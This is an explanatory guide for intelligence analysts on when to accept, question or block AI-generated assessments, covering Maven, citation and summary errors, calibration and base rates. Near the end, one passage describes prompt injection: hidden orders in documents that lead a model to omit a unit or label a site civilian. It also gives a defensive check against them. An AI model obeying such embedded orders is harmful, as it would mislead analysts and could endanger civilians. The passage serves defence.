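# When an intelligence or military analyst should accept, question or block a machine-generated assessment

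## Machine-generated assessments and the three possible responses

A machine-generated assessment is a claim about the world that an AI system has wholly or partly produced. Examples include a statement that a building is a military headquarters and a forecast that a neighbouring army will move within the week. Analysts have long used software to sort, count and search. Newer tools, usually called decision-support systems, also propose conclusions and sometimes actions, but leave the formal decision to a person.

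An analyst can accept a machine-generated assessment and use it, question it by holding it back until someone has checked it, or block it from the decision. The best choice depends on how likely the assessment is to be right, which is hard to judge from a screen, and on what happens if it is wrong.

### From a sensor to a decision

In a hypothetical case, a satellite photographs a two-storey building at the edge of a town. A computer-vision model (software that finds objects in images) marks eight vehicles and an antenna. The decision-support system places those marks on a map beside intercepted radio traffic and an entry from a database of known facilities, then lists the building as a probable headquarters. All of this can happen before anyone reviews it.

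An analyst then opens the entry. She may study the image, read the intercepts and check when the database was last updated, or she may do none of this. If she passes the building on, a reviewer, perhaps a senior analyst or a targeting officer, examines her case for it. The commander who decides whether to strike may see only a name, a location and a short justification.

The same claim can also reach a policymaker. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, condenses forty field reports and the image findings into two paragraphs. The analyst edits them, a reviewer approves the text, and a minister reads that the enemy has moved its headquarters into a town. *ai and expertise*, which a counterintelligence analyst wrote under the pen name Martin for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers hand over their senses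 and their sense-making to a service. AI tools add another delegation inside the service. An early mistake will reach the policymaker unless someone along the way has the time and the means to find it.

### What Maven and the language models produce

The best-known system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how it works, based partly on unpublished Palantir documents. Maven combines many streams of data on one map. In 2024, the version at US Central Command drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video, and the system draws a yellow box around each possible target. A person can confirm or correct the label. The user can then select a target, compare the aircraft or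 other weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result, all in the same system.

Language models work on top of this. One tool, Maven Threads, lets users upload documents and give a model questions and tasks about them. Another, Agent Studio, provides assistants that draw on an organisation's own information. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, has said that the models can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections, find patterns in them over time and help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can have the combined system list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

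These functions originally ran on Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over permitted uses, which requires military vendors to remove Claude from their products. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, though CSIS could not establish which of them would run inside Maven. The change matters to analysts because experience with a tool running one model is weak evidence of how it will perform with another.

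Maven's use has grown quickly. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. A senior Pentagon official, James Mazol, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Wider licensing across the Marine Corps took effect on 1 October, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. The Coast Guard also wants the system, according to Harper (2026), in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*. Adamowski (2026), in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, covers Poland's contract for it. Not all of these users handle targets. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, an article about the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among Maven's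 newer uses.

General-purpose chatbots have spread further still. The Pentagon's portal for them, GenAI.mil, had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*) and has about half a million "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). These figures are weak evidence of how chatbots are used in secret intelligence work, because the portal's version of ChatGPT is for controlled unclassified information (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). The CIA is also adopting AI, and its director, John Ratcliffe, said in mid-2026 that the agency could not wait for a "risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

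During the first 38 days of the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets, about 340 a day. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour. But its evidence concerns speed and staffing, and includes no figure for how often the labels or nominations were wrong.

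### Why some outputs are harder to check

How far an analyst can check an output depends on the kind of work the machine has done. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (Ellison, 2026), a primer for intelligence analysts, mainly distinguishes between AI-facilitated and AI-generated outputs. AI-facilitated outputs come from locating, counting, sorting and summarising, which analysts could do themselves, but more slowly. AI-generated outputs come from techniques that search data for statistical patterns and use them to estimate something nobody has measured. Analysts could not have reached many of these findings unaided.

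In the invented case, the count of eight vehicles is AI-facilitated. If a second model used data on the deliveries, power use and telephone traffic of several thousand buildings to group this one with the known headquarters, that finding would be AI-generated.

The analyst can check the first by counting. In a companion essay, *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, Ellison (2026) identifies two obstacles to checking the second. People usually cannot carry out the same analysis, so they have no result of their own to compare with the machine's. The formula the technique produces may also be so complex that nobody can interpret it as anything more than arithmetic.

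The last step is to check whether the estimate meets the three conditions for soundness in Ellison's primer. The data must contain enough information to reveal the pattern, the analyst must know the subject well enough to interpret it, and the pattern must reappear in comparable data gathered by similar means. Even estimates that meet these conditions are more accurate for the average of a group than for any single member, which matters for targeting because a target is a single member. They may also fail for the wider population if the sample was unrepresentative. They do not reveal causes, and they seldom hold for the future if outside circumstances can change. A later event that matches the prediction does not prove the method sound, because the match may be chance or the prediction may have helped bring the event about.

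Ellison argues from statistical principle and reports no trial with analysts. He also concedes that tools often combine the two kinds of output, as Maven does. A neural network draws the yellow box, but anyone with the image can check whether the object inside it is a truck. An analyst could likewise have written a language model's summary, and she can check it by reading the forty reports. She does have to read them, because a false sentence may look no different from the true ones around it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications. The useful test for an analyst is therefore whether a person could redo the work, whatever technique the machine used.

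The volume of imagery limits even that test. The technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. For AI-facilitated work, Ellison proposes a procedure requiring analysts to compare the automated results with a subset they have produced by hand. This comparison shows how often the tool errs, but not whether it has erred about a particular building.

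### Accept, question, block

An analyst who accepts an assessment uses it as it stands, or passes it on, for a stated purpose. An analyst who questions it suspends its use until someone has done a specified check, such as obtaining a newer image. An analyst who blocks it keeps it out of a product or decision and records why. The block lasts until it is reversed because of new evidence or by a person with authority. An override occurs when a person with authority uses a blocked assessment anyway or sets aside an accepted one.

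An analyst who is uneasy about a nomination but forwards it with a vague caveat has accepted it. An analyst who leaves it in a queue without saying what would resolve the concern has in effect blocked it, but has left no record of doing so. The next shift may then pass it on without knowing that anyone had a concern.

Whether an analyst should accept, question or block an assessment depends on what it will be used for. Suppose the analyst puts the chance that the building is a headquarters at 60 percent. That is high enough to justify photographing it again by satellite tomorrow. The new image will help check the assessment, and if the assessment is wrong, the satellite has wasted only one pass. The same 60 percent may also be enough for a policymaker's background paper, provided the paper gives the likelihood. It is too low for a strike, because four in ten such strikes would hit something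 else. So the analyst can accept the assessment for the satellite and question it for the strike without being inconsistent.

Once a database lists the building as a "probable headquarters", a later user may assume that acceptance for one purpose means acceptance for every purpose, so the record has to keep stating the original purpose. CSET similarly advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a decision-support system, using criteria that reflect the risk.

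The choice can be distorted by automation bias, which is relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants, or by algorithm aversion, which is rejecting output that is reliable enough to use. The concerns in Klare's account of the Iran war are all about automation bias. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, feared that human approval of targets could become "a mere formality". But a high rate of approval does not by itself prove automation bias, because one would also need to know how often the system was right.

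### The US analytic standards

American intelligence agencies had rules for handling uncertain claims well before these tools arrived. The central text is Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. It never mentions AI, but it applies to the analytic product however the analyst arrived at it. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* refers questions of analytic bias to ICD 203.

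Directive 203 requires analysts to identify the sources and methods behind a judgment and to describe anything that affects their quality, including possible deception and the age of the information. A preliminary military assessment found that the maps behind the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, were out of date. Federal News Network reported that ODNI signed a companion standard in December 2024 on citing public and commercial data, including AI services.

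Analysts must also separate underlying information from assumptions and judgments. This is harder with machine outputs, because a judgment can look like information. Under the directive's definitions, a yellow box labeled "launcher" is closer to a judgment, since it is a model's conclusion about an image. Under another standard, analysts should give plausible alternatives, especially when uncertainty is high or an unlikely event would have grave effects. For the invented building, these might include a clinic or a telephone exchange, and a system that offers a single label leaves them out.

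For likelihood, the directive prescribes two sets of terms and ties both to the same percentages:

| Likelihood | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

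Likelihood describes the event or development, while analytic confidence describes the basis for the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. An analyst might write that the building is likely a headquarters, then add in a separate sentence that her confidence is low because the claim rests on one image and an undated database entry. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Many detection models attach a "confidence score" to each label. Despite its name, this score is not analytic confidence, nor is it a dependable likelihood until someone has compared such scores with results.

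The directive dates from 2007, and ODNI lists revisions in January 2015 and June 2023. The amendments to the 2015 text are technical and cover annual training in the standards and the ombuds who hears complaints about analysis. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an official list now in the archives, still includes Directive 203 and notes that all the community's policies are under review. The amended 2015 text therefore appears to be current.

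Some critics want more than technical changes. An article in The Cipher Brief argues that the standards suit an age of scarce, secret information and long written reports, and that tradecraft could become a bureaucratic performance. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center (2024) asks whether AI can meet the standards at all, and calls for an update to make clear "who owns the analysis". The more immediate gap for an analyst reviewing a nomination is that Directive 203 supplies a word for a 70 percent likelihood but no rule for deciding whether 70 percent is enough to act on.

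## Tracing an assessment back to its evidence

An analyst has to know what evidence the 70 percent figure is based on before she can decide whether it is high enough. She finds out by tracing each statement in the machine-generated assessment back to what a person or sensor originally observed. This takes time, so on a routine item she may trace only the statements that the decision depends on.

### Seven steps and an invented example

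1. Split the assessment into separate claims, each of which could be true while the others are false.
2. Find the source of each claim.
3. Open the source itself. A title, a search extract or the tool's own summary is no substitute.
4. Compare the claim with the source, including every number, place and qualification.
5. Write down when the observation took place and who or what made it. A report may be much newer than the observation in it.
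6. Mark which parts of the claim are observation and which are inference.
7. List what the tool did not consult.

In this invented example, a decision-support system reassesses the two-storey building at the edge of the town as a probable brigade headquarters and gives three supporting claims. The analyst traces the claims on 6 May.

| Claim | What the analyst finds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Eight trucks and an antenna stood beside the building on 4 May | The cited satellite image from that day shows them | Accept, with the date |
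| The army leases the building | The cited database entry agrees, but it rests on a land record from 2019 | Question until a colleague obtains the current record |
| A brigade staff moved in during April | The system cites nothing, and she finds no such report | Block, and record why |

The claim about the trucks takes the least work to check. The analyst opens the image, counts eight, and accepts the claim for a situation report. If the system had written "army trucks", she would also have had to look for markings, because ownership would be an inference.

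If the analyst had checked only the citation, she would have found no problem with the lease, because the system reproduced the database entry correctly. She finds the weakness only when she looks for the date of the observation. A survey team copied the land register seven years ago, and the lease may have ended since.

The claim that the staff has arrived has no citation. The analyst searches the forty field reports that the system processed and finds no mention of a move. The claim may still be true, and a colleague may hold a report that she cannot see, but nobody can assess it without a source. She blocks the claim and records her search with the block, so that the next shift does not repeat the search.

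The headquarters label now rests on trucks and an antenna, which would fit a telephone exchange equally well. In the last step, she notes that the system did not search any radio intercepts from after 1 May or any civil directory. She questions the label until someone has checked the intercepts, a directory and the land record.

### What the tool has to supply

An analyst can follow these steps only if the tool shows the evidence and reasoning behind its assessment. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, a Belfer Center report (McMahon, 2024), works out what this requires for two of the nine tradecraft standards in Directive 203: separating information from assumptions and judgments, and analysing alternatives. For the first, McMahon wants the tool to cite documents that the analyst can open, put exact wording in quotation marks and report facts without characterising them. In his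 example, a surveillance report on a suspected spy, the tool should state that the driver ran red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. If it adds that this suggests an attempt to shake off surveillance, it should mark that as an interpretation and cite a source for it. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool should revise its findings. For the second standard, the tool should give plausible alternatives and explain why each is less persuasive than the main judgment.

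McMahon intended his criteria for an experiment he recommended, but he published no results. The paper therefore records what an intelligence analyst in 2024 thought a tool should do, and contains no evidence about whether any tool did it.

The closest later test appears to be *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), which follows the workflow of analysts who study hackers. According to the review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), language models were adequate at judging the relevance of 488 articles, worse at searching across linked web pages, and worse still at drafting a report with attributions and confidence levels. No model produced a draft on complex attribution that analysts would accept. However, some of the models were of GPT-4's class, far behind today's, and the test came from a single organisation.

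Newer models meet one of McMahon's requirements, quotation, much better than older ones. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured how often models backed a clinical claim with a quotation that appears word for word in the source. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for at least 98 percent of claims. The older GPT-4.1 mini did so for between 34 and 63 percent, depending on how the researchers matched quotations to claims. Exact quotations save the analyst time because a text search will find the passage, but she still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim and whether the next sentence contradicts it.

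### Citations that do not exist or do not fit

The best current models almost never invent a source. *NitiBench+* (2026) asked 33 models questions about Thai law and checked every section they cited from memory against the statutes. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. Some small models invented about a fifth of their citations even with a search tool available, because they seldom used it. Models also rarely invent references when they choose from documents they are given, as an intelligence tool might with an agency's archive. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave models a set of papers to cite from, and no model invented more than 1.2 percent of its references.

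Web addresses have been less dependable. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten models from 2025 or earlier and found that 5 to 18 percent of the addresses the models cited did not open. Between 3 and 13 percent of all the cited addresses also had no record in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and probably never existed. When the researchers gave three models a tool for checking their own links, the share of broken links fell below 1 percent.

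An analyst on a classified network can use the agency's document register to make the same distinction. If the agency never issued the cited serial number, the model probably invented it. If the number belongs to a recalled report, the source is real but may have been recalled because it was wrong.

Far more often, the cited source is real but does not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) set models unsolved biomedical questions and found that almost every citation existed, but 15.9 percent of the real ones did not support the statement they were cited for. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports. Among models from the leading laboratories, over 94 percent of links worked and over 80 percent led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39 to 77 percent of the time. Readers have to open the link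 to see the problem, and only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves (2026) in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the failures may come from the method. A language model judged the citations, and the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences that the source may not have been meant to cover. Both models have also since been superseded. Even so, analysts need to open the sources when an assessment cites many of them.

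Two studies of the summaries Google places above its search results show how much such rates depend on the subject and the method. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that the cited pages did not support 11.0 percent of claims. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which covered medical questions, estimated that the cited pages did not support about 43 percent of the statements that could be checked, give or take roughly 12 points. A further 20.8 percent of all statements were factual but had no citation, like the claim about the brigade staff in the invented assessment. An agency therefore cannot rely on a published rate for its own tool and has to trace a sample of the tool's claims to count how many their sources fail to support.

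Errors can also enter between the source and the final text. Many research tools use one AI agent to search, another to take notes and a third to write. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced faulty sentences in three such systems back to the agent that introduced them. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9 to 14.9 percent of sampled sentences, while an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made them in 62.0 percent. In one pattern, a searching agent fabricated a claim and later agents passed it on faithfully. Citations in the three systems' final reports supported 58.7, 28.5 and 7.1 percent of the claims that needed one. A language model did most of the checking here too, and it matched human verdicts on 76 percent of a sample.

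One of the systems sometimes cited its own notes instead of the original documents. An analyst who finds such a citation needs to go back at least one more step to reach the source. Hirsch and colleagues also tried giving the writing agent extracts from the sources instead of another agent's notes. The share of supported claims rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent, though each figure had a standard error of about four points.

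### Summaries that drop a qualification

A summary can cite the right document and still change its meaning. Suppose a field report reads "two of the five launchers may have moved on Tuesday", and the summary reads "launchers are moving". Every word in the summary has some basis in the report, but the summary omits the number, the doubt and the date.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for changes of this kind in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted cases where a finding about a stated number of cases became a general rule, a past result moved into the present tense, or a description became a recommendation. Three of the models broadened the conclusions in 26 to 73 percent of cases. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts.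 Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely on average. The Claude models did best, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may be too high for current ones.

Later work suggests that the problem persists. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that human summaries scored higher than those of five models on four measures of factual consistency. Those measures compare each claim with outside knowledge, so a true statement passes even if it isn't in the source. An analyst needs a stricter test because she has to tell a commander what a particular report contains.

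Intelligence reports are especially easy to distort in a summary because they are full of hedges and similar claims. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) includes both in its instructions for writing passages that deliberately provoke errors. Hedges can result in a summary that changes "may acquire" to "will acquire", and two similar claims placed side by side can result in one that merges them and attaches a detail to the wrong claim. An analyst comparing a summary with its source can use the questions on certainty in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026). They include whether the summary omits words such as "may" or "suggests", whether it keeps "likely" distinct from "possible", and whether it still attributes the claim to the same person or evidence.

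The analyst should also read past the source's opening paragraph. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study used one model and a small set of journals, but the finding may apply to intelligence reports, which also put firm judgments at the top and reservations further down.

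### Old data presented as current

The lease in the invented example is outdated data. The record was once accurate, but the system reproduces it without showing how old it is. The citation works and the source supports the claim, so only the date of observation reveals the problem. The maps behind the Minab strike may have had the same fault.

Chatbots make this mistake with public facts too. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 20 percent had major accuracy problems, a category that includes outdated information. Particle News' *Global study finds AI assistants misstate news in nearly half of responses* describes one answer that named Francis as the sitting pope months after his death. Any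 reader could catch that error, but few would notice an outdated answer about a warehouse that had changed hands.

A record may carry several dates, and the analyst needs the one on which someone last looked at the building. The date the system retrieved the entry is irrelevant, as is the date a clerk last edited it if the clerk only corrected the spelling. If the record does not show when someone last looked, she should treat the age of the information as unknown, however recent the file appears.

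A source can also change after a tool has used it. Some of the apparent errors that *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found were weather figures that had probably been right when Google displayed them. The weather pages had changed by the time the researchers collected them. If a tool saves a copy of each source with the time of retrieval, the analyst can check the assessment against the version the tool used.

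### Several reports with one origin

A system may support a claim with a newspaper story, an embassy cable and a database entry. If the cable quotes the newspaper and the database cites the cable, all three rely on one journalist, and the cable and database entry add almost nothing. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. The signs are a phrase, figure or misspelt name that appears in the earliest item and recurs in later ones. Tracing each report back to its original observer exposes the problem, which is why the fifth step includes recording who made the observation.

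A machine's output can end up being used as evidence for itself. Once the label "probable headquarters" enters a database, another tool may retrieve it as evidence, making the original guess seem independently supported. The database entry should therefore identify the model that produced the label. McMahon warned that analysts may not know when an AI tool generated the findings they build on.

False corroboration matters because decision-makers give more weight to intelligence that other sources support. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Hughes, Carter and colleagues interviewed British officials and ran an exercise with senior ones. Officials were more willing to trust intelligence from AI when non-AI sources they could interpret supported it. This extra trust is sensible only if those sources made their own observations.

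### Evidence that an adversary has shaped

None of the failures described so far involved deliberate deception, but an adversary who knows that machines process the evidence can also change what they find.

False news stories are the best studied method. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions built on false Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives to six chatbots. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed to challenge the falsehood in only 12 of 180 answers, while search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages of results. But one chatbot credited the French magazine *Le Point* with a story it had never published. The story came from a video impersonating *Le Point*, so an analyst would have had to look for it in the magazine itself to catch the error.

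Intelligence analysts should expect poorer results than these, because a newly planted report about a troop movement will seldom come with a published fact-check. Abu-Fadel also describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93 percent of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but 76 percent of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed.

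Decoys corrupt the evidence earlier, when it is collected. An inflatable launcher in a field produces a genuine image, and a computer-vision model may correctly match its shape to a launcher's. The mistake is to infer from the shape that the object works as a launcher. Real equipment needs crews, fuel and supplies, and leaves tracks when it moves. If a launcher sits for weeks without visitors, or looks right in a photograph but gives off no heat when it should be running, an analyst should check it with a second kind of sensor before accepting the label.

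An object in a fabricated or altered image may never have existed. Shadows may not match the stated time, or a road that appears in other pictures of the same place may be missing. A careful forger can remove such flaws, so their absence proves little. The image's origin is better evidence. The analyst can ask the satellite operator for the original file and the record of the pass, and look for another operator's image from the same day. If the picture reached the system through social media and nobody can produce an original, she should question every claim that depends on it.

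Language models receive both their instructions and the documents they process as text, so they may follow an order that someone has hidden in a document. The order could be to leave out a particular unit or to describe a site as civilian, and it might be in white letters on a white page or in a comment field that people never open. An analyst can look for hidden orders by extracting all the text from the file and comparing it with the visible page. She can also run the request again without the suspect document. Removing a source should remove only the claims that depended on it, so if the model's treatment of other documents changes, she should block the original output and send the file to the security staff.

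## Estimating how likely the assessment is to be right

Once the analyst knows what an assessment is based on, she has to estimate how likely it is to be true. The percentage on her screen is rarely enough. She also needs to know how common the object or event in question is, how often the system has been right before, and whether it is now working under similar conditions.

### Base rates

The base rate is how common the thing sought is among all the cases examined. In an invented example, a detector searches satellite images of 10,000 sites for missile launchers. It flags 90 percent of the sites that have a launcher and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sites that don't. The results depend heavily on how many launchers there are:

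| | 100 sites have launchers | 2,000 sites have launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 90 | 1,800 |
| False flags | 495 | 400 |
| All flags | 585 | 2,200 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 82% |

The detector is equally good in both cases. With 100 launchers, most flags are false because 5 percent of 9,900 sites is far more than 90 percent of 100. In that case, an analyst who mistook the 90 percent detection rate for the chance that a flag is right would overestimate that chance by 75 percentage points. In Directive 203's terms, a flag is "very unlikely" to be right in the first case and "very likely" in the second.

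A shorter calculation uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A flag is 18 times more probable at a site with a launcher (90 percent divided by 5 percent). The analyst multiplies the odds before the flag by this ratio:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

With 100 launchers, the odds start at 1 to 99 and become 18 to 99, a probability of 15 percent. With 2,000 launchers, the odds start at 1 to 4 and become 18 to 4, a probability of 82 percent.

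The analyst seldom knows how many launchers there are, so she should try a range. If other intelligence suggests between 100 and 300, the chance that a flag is right is between 15 and 36 percent. The range has to cover only launchers at the sites the detector searched. If a colleague had already narrowed the list to known missile bases, the base rate would be higher than for the whole region.

According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, the programme was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. That would matter little in a square kilometre full of tanks, but if the area held a single launcher, false detections would far outnumber the correct one.

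### Calibration

A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match results, so that about 80 percent of the claims it marks "80 percent" prove true. An agency can check this by collecting past claims now known to be true or false and grouping them by score. Suppose a system marked 200 claims about launchers "90 percent" and 150 of them proved true. The analyst should then treat a launcher claim marked "90 percent" as 75 percent likely to be true. She needs a separate correction for each range of scores, because a system that is overconfident at 90 percent may be accurate at 60 percent.

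The corrected figure is uncertain, especially when it is based on few claims. If 150 of 200 claims are correct, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is 69 to 80 percent, but if 15 of 20 are correct, it widens to 53 to 89 percent.

Statisticians call this grouping method binning. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) describe several alternatives in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts scores into probabilities. Isotonic regression allows a curve of any shape, provided that a higher score never gives a lower probability. This flexibility makes it more likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample. When the researchers applied isotonic regression to a model that forecast rain, the average gap between stated probabilities and results fell from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points, but the share of correct forecasts barely changed,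 from 79.5 to 79.7 percent.

Intelligence agencies will often struggle to find enough past claims with known outcomes to estimate how likely a new one is to be right. Forces may never visit a suspected headquarters, and the claims they do follow up are probably the ones that looked most convincing. The recorded outcomes can also be wrong, even for trivia questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found that automatic scoring had marked seven correct trivia answers from two models as errors.

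A corrected probability also reflects the base rate in the area where the system made those 200 claims. Suppose half the sites in that area had launchers. The odds of a launcher were 1:1 before a claim and 3:1 after it, so a score of 90 percent has a likelihood ratio of 3. If only one site in ten has a launcher in a new area, the same score raises the odds there from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25 percent. In the original area, the analyst should use 75 percent without adjusting it for the base rate, which it already includes. The calculation for the new area assumes that the system can tell launchers from other objects equally well in both places.

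### Language models' stated confidence

A language model will give a percentage when asked how confident it is. But *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that this number is generated text like the rest of the answer, and that models have learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy inside the models it examined, but the confidence those models stated, which is normally all an analyst sees, was almost unrelated to that information.

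The gap between confidence and accuracy varies with the difficulty of the question. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, which were 88 percent confident on average but right 79 percent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. When the margin was narrowest, their average estimate was 34.2 percent, but the true probability was 9.6 percent. A correction based on routine questions will therefore be too small for difficult ones.

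These models were from 2025 or earlier, and in the age test, those that reason in writing before they answer were already well calibrated on average. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including more recent ones, on 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Guessing at random and stating 25 percent each time would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test. An agency therefore has to test the exact model it uses, especially if the model is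 small. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right.

Questions that nobody has answered yet are a harder test and closer to much intelligence work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematical conjectures that it had at least a 50 percent chance of resolving. For the 87 conjectures in the main analysis, the model estimated its chance of success at 61.7 percent on average, but it resolved nine, or 10.3 percent. The gap may be a different size in intelligence work, because the model was predicting its own success rather than judging a claim about the world.

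The model's estimates were still useful for ranking. It resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75 percent or more, but only 5 of the other 70. An analyst who has time to check only some of a system's claims could likewise use a badly calibrated score to decide which to check first.

The score also depends on how the request for it is worded. Meyer and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash to rate again answers the models had already given, changing the wording of the request but not its meaning. Between 4 and 9 percent of the ratings moved across an 80 percent threshold. An agency should therefore fix the wording and calibrate the scores it produces.

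### Agreement across repeated runs

Another way to measure confidence is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Meyer and colleagues compared this method with stated confidence on 99 trivia questions, using three extra runs. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50 percent is no better than chance. Stated confidence reached 96 percent for DeepSeek and 94 percent for Sonnet, while agreement reached 77 and 79 percent. All three extra runs repeated the mistake for six of the 17 wrong answers. These figures are rough because there were so few errors.

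*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers, with 50 runs per question. Agreement between runs predicted correctness only weakly. On difficult science questions, when at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's runs agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. That percentage is probably lower for today's models, which are far ahead of GPT-4.1.

Reasoning can reduce a model's errors while making the remaining ones harder to detect by repeating the question. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30 to 49 percent. Reasoning also cut by a factor of 2.7 the share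 of questions that the models got wrong in most runs.

When a model makes the same mistake every time, its answers are as consistent as correct ones would be. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues in which error detectors based on consistency did worse than chance on such mistakes. Fifty runs on the suspected headquarters that all use the 2019 land record would repeat any error in it. Disagreement between runs is more informative. If five runs give three different uses for the building, the analyst has good reason to question any one of them.

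### Whether written reasoning reflects the real cause

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reader may take this as a record of how the model reached its conclusion. Researchers call the reasoning "faithful" if it is such a record. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines faithfulness more exactly, as requiring that anything in the request that affects the answer does so through the written reasoning. If part of the request changes the answer directly, the reasoning may look plausible, but it is not what produced the answer.

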